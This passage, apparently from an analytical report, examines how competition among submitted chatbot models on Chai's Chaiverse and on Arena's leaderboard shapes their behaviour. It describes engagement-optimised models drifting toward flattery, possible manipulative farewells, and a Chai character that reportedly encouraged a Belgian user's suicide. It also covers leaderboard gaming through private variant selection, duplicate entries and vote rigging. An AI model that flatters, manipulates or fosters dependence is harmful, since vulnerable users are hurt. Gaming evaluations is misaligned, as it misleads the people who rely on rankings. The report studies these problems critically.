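Collina and colleagues also tested how easily biases cancel out. A language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios to represent the user, then scored them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions to represent the providers. The best weighted mix of the providers' scores had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. In a similar test with people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average of the film scores did worse than the best single provider, so the weights matter. In simulated markets with up to six providers,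 the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees.

These results are encouraging for doctors choosing between drug companies' models, but they apply less well to a marketplace run on votes. The results assume that the user correctly judges how much each model will benefit her, and someone who rates the flattering answer at 8 and the candid one at 7 has misjudged. They also assume that the providers' biases point in different directions. If every developer values flattery more than users would on reflection, every weighted average of the developers' preferences also overvalues it, and adding developers with the same bias won't help.

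Most real users also want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. A comparable alignment condition protects all of them if providers can offer each user a different model, but it may not if each provider must offer everyone the same one.

Their counterexample has two providers who know the answer to a question and two users who don't. In one version, the first provider gets 1/3 of a point if user A answers correctly and 2/3 if user B gives up. The second provider's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. A public model informs both users or neither, so each provider gets 1/3 by telling and 2/3 by staying silent, and both stay silent. With personalised models, the first provider would tell A and the second would tell B, so both users would learn the answer.

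A submitted fine-tune is usually closer to the public model, although it can adapt to what a user tells it. Personalisation does not solve the problem of flattery, because the theorem still assumes that users judge their own benefit correctly.

### Competition for market share

On a marketplace of submitted models, most developers care more about being chosen than about what users do next. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. In its setup, providers all fine-tune the same base model and compete for market share, and users pick whichever model is right for them. The paper finds that improving the base model can leave users worse off.

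In one example, three developers predict whether each user needs answer 1 or answer 0. Answer 1 is right for 60% of users, and the base model can't tell users apart. A single developer would always answer 1 and be wrong for 40% of users. When three compete, two answer 1 and the third answers 0, because serving 40% of users alone is better than splitting all users three ways. Every user can then find a correct model, so the share left with a wrong answer falls from 40% to zero.

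Now the base model improves and can sort users into two equal groups. In the first group, 60% need answer 0. In the second, 80% need answer 1. A single developer would be wrong only 30% of the time. With three competing developers, the first group still gets both answers. In the second group, a developer who switched to answer 0 would win 20% of its users instead of a third, so all three answer 1. The other 20% of that group, or 10% of all users, can't get a correct answer from any developer.

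In the simplest version of the theory, at least one of m developers offers the less common answer only if more than 1/m of users need it. With ten developers, at least one would serve a 20% minority. In simulations with real images, Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that a more accurate shared base model can leave users worse off when developers compete. In a ten-category task, a single developer would make fewer errors using the image model VGG16 as the base than using ResNet18, but with three to eight developers, users did better when the shared base was ResNet18.

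The two results don't contradict each other. Both assume that users recognise what is good for them, but Collina's providers want to influence decisions, while Jagadeesan's want customers. The harm in Jagadeesan's case comes from lost variety and would occur even if nobody flattered or deceived anyone. A marketplace could have both this loss of variety and hidden harm.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) is closer to the case of flattery. It studies creators who compete for engagement and can attract it with quality or with tricks such as clickbait. Ranking by engagement rewards both, and can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. It can also give the platform less engagement than ranking by quality would. Average quality can fall when tricks become harder to produce. This could happen if creators need quality to make users tolerate the tricks,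 because creators who use fewer tricks would then need less quality.

Users can also lose when nothing is hidden. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), a provider can run its model in a cheap mode, which is 70% accurate and costs 25 cents to run, or an expensive one, which is 90% accurate and costs $1. It charges 25% above cost, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth two cents to the user. The cheap mode would leave her about $1.09 better off after paying, and the expensive one 55 cents. The provider picks the expensive mode because it earns 25 cents from it and only about 6 from the cheap one. The user stays because the rival's cheap mode, which is 50% accurate and costs 50 cents to run, would leave her only about 38 cents better off.

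Two other papers from 2026 complicate these predictions. *Market Games for Generative Models* adds a platform between the models and their users, and finds that there may be no stable outcome in which each party sticks to one strategy. Theorems about equilibrium would then be of little use for predicting which models users encounter. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* finds that competition between information providers can make a user's decisions more accurate while lowering total welfare, which includes the providers' own gains. A platform that wants to protect users therefore has to decide whose welfare to measure.

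### Signs of good and bad competition

An operator can check how well votes reflect harm that appears later by asking a sample of users to judge the same answers again after a month. Experts would have to judge answers whose quality users can't assess even in hindsight, such as medical advice. If the ranking barely changes, votes are probably rewarding what users value. But if the most popular models drop, competition is pushing developers to win votes with answers that serve users less well. Chai's reward models showed a similar gap between conversation length and return visits.

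The operator can also give all the models questions with known answers. If the models err in different directions, competition may correct the errors. If nearly all of them lean toward agreeing with the user, adding more models of the same kind won't help. The same test would also reveal lost variety, which would appear as a group of questions that no model gets right.

The platform's accounts also offer signs of whether competition helps or harms users. Reputation can restrain a developer who earns steady income under a lasting name, but it does little to restrain one who can return next week under a new name. It also works only if users have a good alternative to switch to. If the second-best model is far behind, the leading model can get worse without losing users.

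## Chaiverse: outside developers' models ranked by chat-app users

Chaiverse is the most complete real-world example of a marketplace for submitted models. Outside developers submit fine-tuned models, users of the Chai app vote on them, and Chai can serve the winners to all its users. The platform opened on 4 April 2023. Most of the public evidence about it comes from the company's own papers, posts and interviews.

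People use the app to talk to characters, such as a "goth friend" or a therapist. Each character has a name, a picture and a short description, usually written by another user. The model is the software that generates the character's replies, and several models can be used for the same character. Votes for a model therefore partly reflect how well it plays characters that other people invented.

### From upload to leaderboard

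A developer uploads her fine-tune to Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, then submits it with a software package from Chai. According to Chai's page for the package, this takes less than ten minutes. Chai converts the model to run faster and hosts it on its own computers. Developers can also submit a custom prompt, a blend of several models, or a reward model that chooses among another model's replies.

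The voters are users who have entered the app's experimental mode and agreed to share their conversations. In a January 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder and chief executive, William Beauchamp, said that users see two replies without the models' names and pick the better one, and that about 5,000 replies are enough to rank a model accurately. If each reply produced one vote, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about 1.4 percentage points, or 10 rating points. But these voters volunteered to try experimental models and may not want the same things as the app's other users.

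Developers can download their model's rank and users' comments. Chai also offered cash prizes based on rank, advertising a total of $1 million. Beauchamp said in the interview that Chai had paid out more than $100,000, and that the money hadn't changed how often people submitted models but had helped some of them train larger ones. On its Chaiverse website, Chai lists feedback, recognition and the satisfaction of building a popular model as the biggest reasons for entering. If that is right, ending the prizes would barely weaken the selection pressure, because developers already compete for popularity itself.

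Most submissions go no further, and Beauchamp said that Chai could disregard the bottom 80%. The best ones could reach all of the app's users. *Introducing*, Chai's announcement of Chaiverse v0.0.1 65B, describes the model as the company's first to come directly from community crowdsourcing. Chai made it the default for all users, but the announcement doesn't name the submitted models that went into it.

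### From thirty days to three hours

Chai used to compare models by day-30 retention, so each test took a month. Beauchamp told Latent Space that side-by-side votes had cut the wait to about three hours. His team had once struggled to test five models a month, but by January 2025 it was testing at least 100 a week, including the company's own experiments. He didn't say what share came from outside developers. Chai's announcement gives a total of more than 7,000 models in twelve months, or about 135 a week.

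Faster tests speed up selection. In the earlier traffic example, a flattering variant that won 55% of votes took 44 rounds to grow from 10% to 90% of the traffic. Those rounds would take more than three and a half years at thirty days each, compared with five and a half days at three hours each. Real change would be slower because developers need time to train new models, but they can try dozens of ideas in the time that one retention test used to take.

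A three-hour test also misses delayed harm, and its ranking predicts retention only if the replies users vote for also bring them back.

Beauchamp's account of how developers improve closely resembles Lewontin's conditions. A newcomer's first model almost always scores badly, perhaps 1,000 or 1,100 points. The next several attempts bring no improvement, then one works, and the developer keeps that change and builds on it. Chai tries to give developers more feedback than a score, but Beauchamp said people can optimise pretty well with the score alone. A developer can therefore make her model more popular without knowing what users like about it.

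### Choosing a model for each conversation

Chai's January 2024 white paper counted 1,211 submitted models. At that time developers were mostly fine-tuning models with seven or thirteen billion weights. Some of the results told good stories, while others were more intelligent or more fun. The white paper proposes a router, which Chai calls a controller, to match models to conversations. It gives each model and each conversation a score for several qualities, then combines them:

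score(m | C) = θ_m · x_C

Here θ_m is the list of the model's strengths, and x_C is the list of what the conversation calls for. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the white paper's example, the qualities are role-play, creativity and being informative. The model's strengths are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the conversation's needs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7:

(0.1 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.49

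Suppose a second model is better at role-play and less creative, with strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. Its score is 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.21, or 0.56, so the router sends it the conversation, even though its strengths add up to the same total as the first model's. A router like this can keep specialist models in use even if they would lose on a single leaderboard.

The white paper describes two ways to obtain these numbers. In collaborative filtering, which YouTube uses to recommend videos, software learns them from users' behaviour. This avoids having to choose the qualities by hand, but the learned qualities are hard to interpret, and Chai would have to retrain the system often to cover new models. In content-based filtering, people choose the qualities and a language model such as GPT-4 scores each submitted model on them. This would let an operator add honesty or safety to the list.

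Screen time is Chai's main measure of success, but changes to the app's design also affect it, so the white paper breaks it down into signals about individual messages: retries, star ratings and how long the conversation continued afterwards. None of these signals measures whether a reply was true or did harm.

The company's later accounts disagree about the controller. *Introducing* credits it with raising engagement by more than 20%. Beauchamp told Latent Space that predicting the best model for each request was expensive and brought little improvement. He preferred blending, in which the app picks at random from a few good models for each reply, so one conversation can include replies from both a smart model and a funny one.

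If every model in a blend gets an equal share of the replies, a developer whose model ranks first gets no more traffic than one whose model barely qualified. This is less harsh than giving all the traffic to the top model, but competition to qualify is still severe if four out of five submissions fail.

### Chai's engagement experiments

Chai was optimising for engagement before Chaiverse opened. Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests in 2023 on groups of 10,000 new users and reported that choosing replies with a reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased retention by more than 30%.

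A reward model with only 124 million weights lengthened conversations by about 50% after training on 24 million examples of users' reactions. Each tenfold increase in training data added roughly 11 percentage points to the increase, and the gains had not levelled off.

Selection on the app therefore works at two levels. Votes influence which models Chai serves, and the reward model selects which of a model's draft replies the user sees. By January 2025, according to Beauchamp, the app was generating 16 drafts for each reply. Suppose each draft has a 1 in 16 chance of flattering the user and the reward model always scores flattering drafts highest. About 64% of the replies users see would then be flattering, compared with about 6% of all drafts, because a reply would be flattering whenever at least one of its 16 drafts was.

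According to its company timeline, Chai also trained the chat model itself in May 2023 to make sessions less likely to end. That goal could reward manipulative farewells, in which a companion character makes a user feel guilty for leaving, though the timeline doesn't mention them.

*Blending Is All You Need* reports a later test, in which a blend of three models with six to thirteen billion weights competed against GPT-3.5, the much larger OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. For each group of users, the researchers measured engagement at time t as:

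E(t) = users active within Δ of time t / all users in the group

Here Δ is a fixed length of time. People who stop using the app stay in the group and count as zero, so the measure reflects both how long people chat and whether they return. The blend beat GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention. The paper gives the group size as at least 10,000 users in one place and 5,000 in another.

The comparison favoured the smaller models in one respect. Chai had fine-tuned all three on conversations and used a reward model to choose their replies, and the paper describes no such tuning for GPT-3.5. But tuning can't fully explain the result, because each of the three models, used alone, did worse than GPT-3.5.

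The researchers think blending works partly because each model reads the earlier replies and picks up qualities from the models that wrote them. Flattery could spread the same way. If one model opens with compliments, the next may continue in that tone, so a user who rates the second reply would partly be rating the first model.

Chai says in its white paper that its own models had raised day-30 engagement by 20% over GPT-3.5 during a four-month period, and that combining the top Chaiverse models raised it by another 40%. The total gain is 68% (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). This is the company's own figure, given without group sizes or margins of error. The white paper also doesn't separate the benefit of using outsiders' models from the benefit of combining models.

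### What winners passed on

Chaiverse made it easy for developers to build on each other's work. Chai directed new entrants to a Hugging Face collection of models and datasets that included past winners' solutions, so a newcomer could start from a model that users already liked. Chai also ran a channel where developers could share datasets.

An early competition passed on even more. According to Chai's announcement of the terms, every entrant would start from the same three-billion-weight model and receive a large dataset and the company's reward model. Chai would then retrain the winners' models in versions with six and thirteen billion weights. The larger versions couldn't copy the smaller ones' weights, but they could use the same data and training method. The shared reward model could also give all the entries a similar bias before any user had voted, and competition would do little to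 correct it.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through conversations. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers Chai's practices from July to September 2025. Chai told eSafety that it fine-tuned its models on people's past conversations, so replies from popular models can become training examples for later ones. The company said it removed harmful content beforehand and penalised toxic replies during training. But those filters target prohibited material such as self-harm content, so ordinary flattery would probably pass.

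### Which traits won votes

The clearest clue to why some models win on the leaderboard is a remark Beauchamp made to Latent Space about swearing. He said people find it funny when an AI swears, and that he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear. He was giving an example of a superficial improvement and described no experiment, so the 20% isn't a measurement. But the remark suggests that a developer could gain votes with a trick that has little to do with the quality of the conversation.

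Beauchamp also recalled that early users loved getting compliments from the AI. The first popular character on the app was a therapist, and its 20 or so users spent an average of 20 minutes with it. He concluded that people wanted to talk without being judged. His account is consistent with flattery winning votes, but it describes a time before Chaiverse and doesn't compare any submitted models.

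*Introducing* reports that Chaiverse v0.0.1 improved on the previous model by 32% in intelligence, 47% in creativity and 55% in alignment, but doesn't explain how Chai measured these qualities. It defines alignment as respecting the user's intent, so a model that goes along with a user's bad idea could score higher than one that objects.

Beauchamp argued that the votes can be trusted because a typical session lasts 90 minutes and users can easily switch to a rival app, so a company can't trick them for long. He also said that people with depression or eating disorders had told Chai that its AI helped them. His point about switching is the economists' argument about reputation, and it applies better to boring replies than to flattery, which a user may enjoy for months without noticing any harm.

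Researchers could test this directly, because entrants had to upload their models to Hugging Face. They could give winning and losing models the same questions and measure how often each agrees with a mistaken user. If the winners agreed more often than losers built from the same base model, that would be evidence that voting had favoured sycophancy, or something that tends to come with it. The test would work only if enough of the losing models are still online.

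### The Belgian case and Chai's safety measures

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reported that a Belgian man who had become extremely anxious about climate change died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a character on Chai. His widow gave the newspaper the chat logs and said he would still be alive without the chatbot. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the character expressed love and jealousy, told him that his wife and children were dead, and, by his widow's account, encouraged him to kill himself. These replies were dangerous for someone in his condition, though it's impossible to know what would have happened without the app.

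The model behind the character was Chai's own fine-tune of GPT-J, so the case isn't evidence about submitted models, but it does show a danger in the goal they compete for. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that GPT-J's developer was not to blame, because Chai had optimised the model "towards being more emotional, fun and engaging". Six weeks of intensive use would also have looked like success on all of Chai's engagement measures.

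Beauchamp told Vice that the company had worked around the clock to add helpful text beneath conversations about unsafe subjects. When Vice tested the app after the change, the app still gave very harmful information about suicide on request.

In April 2025 two US senators wrote to Chai to ask about its safety measures, its training data and how many people work on safety. Their letter warned that sycophantic attention from chatbots could lead to dangerous attachment (Senator Padilla's office, 2025).

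eSafety obtained answers to similar questions for the period from July to September 2025. Chai reported 6.5 safety staff, a figure that included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. The regulator found that Chai had no robust age checks and did nothing when it detected users below its minimum age. It also found that Chai didn't direct users to help when it detected messages about self-harm. Chai gave a different account, in which a separate model took over and offered resources. eSafety did not test the companies' systems itself.

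Chai told the regulator that its staff red-teamed each model before release, meaning that they tried to provoke harmful replies, and that it regularly red-teamed all models in production. But users first encounter a submitted model in the experimental mode, before general release, and Chai didn't make clear whether it red-teams models before that point. If Chai was still testing 100 models a week, each of its 6.5 safety staff would have had to examine about 15 a week.

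Chai also described a "family friendly score", which measures how much pornographic output a model produces when users interact with it. The company used the score to penalise toxic replies during fine-tuning. eSafety's report doesn't mention whether the score appears on the Chaiverse leaderboard or affects a submitted model's rank. Displaying a low score beside a model's name may warn developers and users, but it reduces selection for harmful traits only if the model loses votes or traffic as a result.

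Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai sometimes used a safety test to get past a particular issue, and that within a month the models did so well that the test was no longer needed. But if users keep voting for swearing, for example, later models may start swearing again once Chai stops testing for it, so the test is still useful even when every current model passes.

In *Introducing*, the company also warns that guardrails can ruin users' experience, and reports an 80% reduction in the "false-negative rate" with no loss of safety. A false negative normally means harmful content that a filter misses, but the context suggests that Chai meant harmless messages it had wrongly blocked.

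Chai's stated rules have since become stricter. According to its *Safety Center* as of November 2026, Chai limits the app to adults and checks ages by selfie or identity document. Software scans every user message for self-harm content, and if it finds any, the app either refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply. Users who say they intend to harm themselves are referred to crisis services.

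Scanning the user's messages is a sensible control for a marketplace because it works no matter which model is answering or how carefully its developer trained it. But it wouldn't catch a model that encourages emotional dependence in a user who never mentions self-harm.

### The App Store review and the state of submissions

App stores also rank the Chai app itself. Beauchamp told Latent Space that these rankings depend on retention, spending and user ratings, and that a high position brings in new users. Chai's position fell in 2024 when technical failures drove users away. Models that keep people coming back therefore also help Chai attract new users.

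In July 2026 Chai (2026) announced in a press release that Apple's App Store was reviewing its app. Beauchamp called the latest version the safest so far. The company had built a new "AI governance system" that gave its staff more ways to oversee the models, and the whole team had worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to release it as fast as possible. Chai then had about 15 people and more than $100 million in annual revenue. The press release includes no test results and doesn't explain what prompted the review. By November 2026 the Safety Center described the app as rated 18+ on Apple's store, which suggests Apple still offered it, but the outcome of the review is unclear.

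It is also unclear whether outsiders can still submit models. In December 2025 Chai still described people around the world training specialist models for the platform on its Chaiverse website, and in April 2026 it was advertising the $1 million prize on the page for its submission software. But that same month, Chai's main website described the hundreds of models it was serving as "in-house trained". In its answers to eSafety, Chai listed about 44% of its production models as its own and the rest as commercial, with no community fine-tunes.

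These statements could all be true. eSafety asked only about models in production, so its figures exclude any that outsiders were testing in the experimental mode. A winning model could also count as Chai's own once the company had retrained it, which was the plan in the early competition. But it would now be harder for an outsider to compete with Chai's own models. In December 2025 Chai added two models to its blend, each with 235 billion weights, and reported that screen time and revenue both rose by 25%.

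## Arena's leaderboard: which answers win votes and how developers game the ranking

Chai has published little about which replies its users prefer, but Arena has published far more, including the largest public record of blind votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by mid-2026.

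Arena earns its money by selling AI labs and other companies detailed analyses of how users judge their models. The Next Web put this revenue at an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026. Arena therefore ranks some of its own customers, so it matters who may test models there and on what terms.

To rank higher, a developer can give voters more of what they like or exploit how the site tests models and counts votes.

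### Bold text and varied vocabulary

The most detailed analysis of what voters like is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which covers about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Like Arena, it collects blind pairwise votes. The analysis excludes ties and measures each answer as it stood when the user voted.

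Their method adds features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

The odds are A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, on a scale where 400 rating points equal ln(10), or about 2.3. Each Δ is a difference between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, such as how much more bold text A's answer has. Each γ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning.

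The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
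| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

If two models are equally strong, 11% higher odds of winning mean the answer with more bold text gets 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. That advantage equals about 18 rating points, roughly half the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers contain more lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature measured on its own includes some of the others' effects. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It is almost unrelated to length. It may partly reflect technical terms, which could also make an answer more specific.

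All these figures control for which model wrote each answer. Otherwise, if a strong model used a lot of bold text, bold text would appear to win votes that the model had won by being right. Giving every model its own β removes its constant habits from the comparison, leaving only differences among answers by the same model. Without this control, bold text would appear to raise the odds by 29.1%, vocabulary variety by 32.3% and longer sentences by 23.7%. With it, the first two figures fall to the 11.0% and 16.8% in the table. The figure for sentence length falls to 2.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, because the models that habitually wrote long sentences won for other reasons.

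Bold text and vocabulary variety are therefore the two traits with the best-supported link to votes. This doesn't prove that adding bold text to an answer would win votes, because models may use more of it in answers that are well organised anyway. Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment with identical content in different formats could settle the question.

Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Formatting may help people judge an answer when they have little other information. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

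Presentation decides only a small share of votes. The formula predicted the winner in 63.5% of comparisons when it used model identity and formatting, and in 64.2% when length and language were added. Selection can still act on a small advantage, as the traffic example with a 51% win rate showed.

### Subtracting style and tone

Compar:IA borrowed its method from Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* in August 2024. The method estimates how much presentation contributes to winning and removes that contribution from each model's score. They measured length and the use of headings, bold text and lists.

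They divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes text), the result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. A 20-token difference therefore counts for far more between short answers, where a reader would notice it.

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting much less. On Compar:IA, bold text had a larger estimated effect than length, but the two studies measured length differently, so their estimates aren't directly comparable.

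Style control can change a ranking drastically. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The adjusted order isn't necessarily more accurate, even if many people would find it more plausible. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests that don't use votes. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after they controlled for formatting and 0.635 after they applied all their controls. Formatting control also lowered the correlation with six other capability tests, though each comparison covered few models and none of the differences was conclusive.

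A likely reason is that good models also tend to format well. If a clear layout is part of a good answer, removing its effect from the ranking penalises real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, because the gap shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

Style control weakens the incentive to decorate answers because it removes the average benefit of each feature it measures. Developers can still benefit from features it leaves out, which once included tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. A language model sorted the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, using only the chatbot's wording.

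According to Arena, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users asking the chatbot to make fun of them. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points, far larger than the effect of any formatting feature on Compar:IA. But these win rates don't control for the model, so part of the gap may exist because better models are also more cheerful.

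Arena has used the same technique against a bias unrelated to the answer. Since March 2026, it has turned some ordinary chats into blind comparisons partway through. Arena found that a model did better if the earlier replies came from the company that made it, and it now corrects the scores for this.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that had competed on Arena was a different one, with "Experimental" in its name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version.

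Arena's tone analysis suggests that some of Meta's customising helped the experimental Maverick win votes through style. When Chen and colleagues controlled for formatting, emoji and tone, Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The analysis can't show how Meta trained Maverick or how much of its appeal came from useful answers.

People complained publicly that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get. A marketplace that runs the submitted models itself would remove this mismatch, because users would receive the same version that won the votes. But a model tuned to please voters would then also get the traffic.

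### The best of 27

A developer can also submit many versions and keep the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. Developers could see the results and choose which variant to release, and Arena didn't publish scores for the rest.

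Choosing this way raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. A score based on a limited number of votes contains some luck, measured by its standard error. A thousand votes leave a standard error of roughly 10 rating points. If luck follows the usual bell curve, a variant has a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard errors above its true strength. The chance that all 27 variants stay below that line is:

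0.974²⁷ ≈ 0.49

On average, the highest score among 27 variants is 2.0 standard errors above that variant's true strength. With a standard error of 10 points, that is a 20-point overestimate, which implies a win rate of about 53% against a model that is actually just as good.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
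|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

More votes reduce the effect. In sample data published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, its software for calculating scores, the experimental Maverick had a standard error of about 4 points. With that error, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 8 points by chance.

In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It objected to a simulation that showed gains of more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The bell-curve arithmetic gives a gain close to Arena's estimate, about 14 points for the best of 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each. If the winner of 27 variants gains 20 points by luck from 1,000 private votes, then collects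 9,000 new votes after release, pooling all the votes would leave only 2 of those points. But a company that announces its rank on launch day benefits before the new votes arrive.

Real variants also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes don't remove that part of the gain. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the standard error of their scores. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the best variant scores about 28 points above average. On average, 14 of those points are luck and 14 are a real advantage with voters. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because private tests help companies find their best models, but whether users benefit depends on why voters preferred the winner.

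### Who gets the data

Each comparison gives a developer another example of what users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. They found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

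Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and gave 40.9%, but the two sides mostly differed in which models they counted. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models and excludes open-weight ones such as Llama. In the published paper, the two groups together have 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, because users want to try them, and that large companies submit more models. Any provider could test as many variants as Arena had room for. Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, had tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The authors say that Cohere began private testing only to study its effects.

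To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to the number, but ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, so the experiment is evidence that a model can learn to do better on the kind of prompt Arena's users write.

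LMArena has argued that developers can't prepare for its test because about 70% of each month's prompts are new. New prompts prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn voters' general preferences, such as a liking for long and cheerful replies. Arena also gives developers of unreleased models the conversations from their tests to help them improve, so what voters preferred in one test can shape later models.

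### Near-duplicates and rigged votes

A developer can submit the same model twice under different names, or submit two versions too similar for anyone to tell apart. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies, which scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena pointed out that the margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could explain the difference. A developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from this chance variation. With two copies and a standard error of 10, the better score is about 6 points too high on average.

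Duplicates also distort a ranking when they all stay public. Five copies of the leading model would push every rival down four places without changing anyone's score. On a platform that samples models evenly, the copies would together collect five times as much data as a single entry, and in a blend that splits traffic evenly, they would get five shares. An operator could prevent this by giving each developer one share to divide among all its entries.

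Vote rigging means casting votes to favour a model regardless of its answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulations, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, in which only a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. One reason is that the top scores are so close that a change of a few points can move a model several places.

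The researchers also tested several defences in simulation and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. Another team, which published *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), warned Arena of the problem in August 2024 and helped it develop protections. Neither team ran its experiments on the live site.

Arena has since described some of its filters. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that removes votes from conversations where the user tries to find out which model is answering. This filter affects less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 Arena began excluding users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. It has not said how many votes this second filter removes, and it is hard to know how many rigged votes remain. Rigging is a greater danger on a marketplace where rank brings traffic or prize money, particularly for new models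 with few genuine votes.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results to the developer only |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, as capacity allows |
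| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper rivals, whatever their licence |
| Favour comparisons that most reduce uncertainty | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The list of retired models addresses a complaint from Singh and colleagues, who had found that 205 of 243 models had silently stopped appearing, although Arena's official list named only 47. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

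Arena has also acted on some problems that the recommendations don't cover. Since September 2025, it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ, which directly addresses the Maverick problem. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score.

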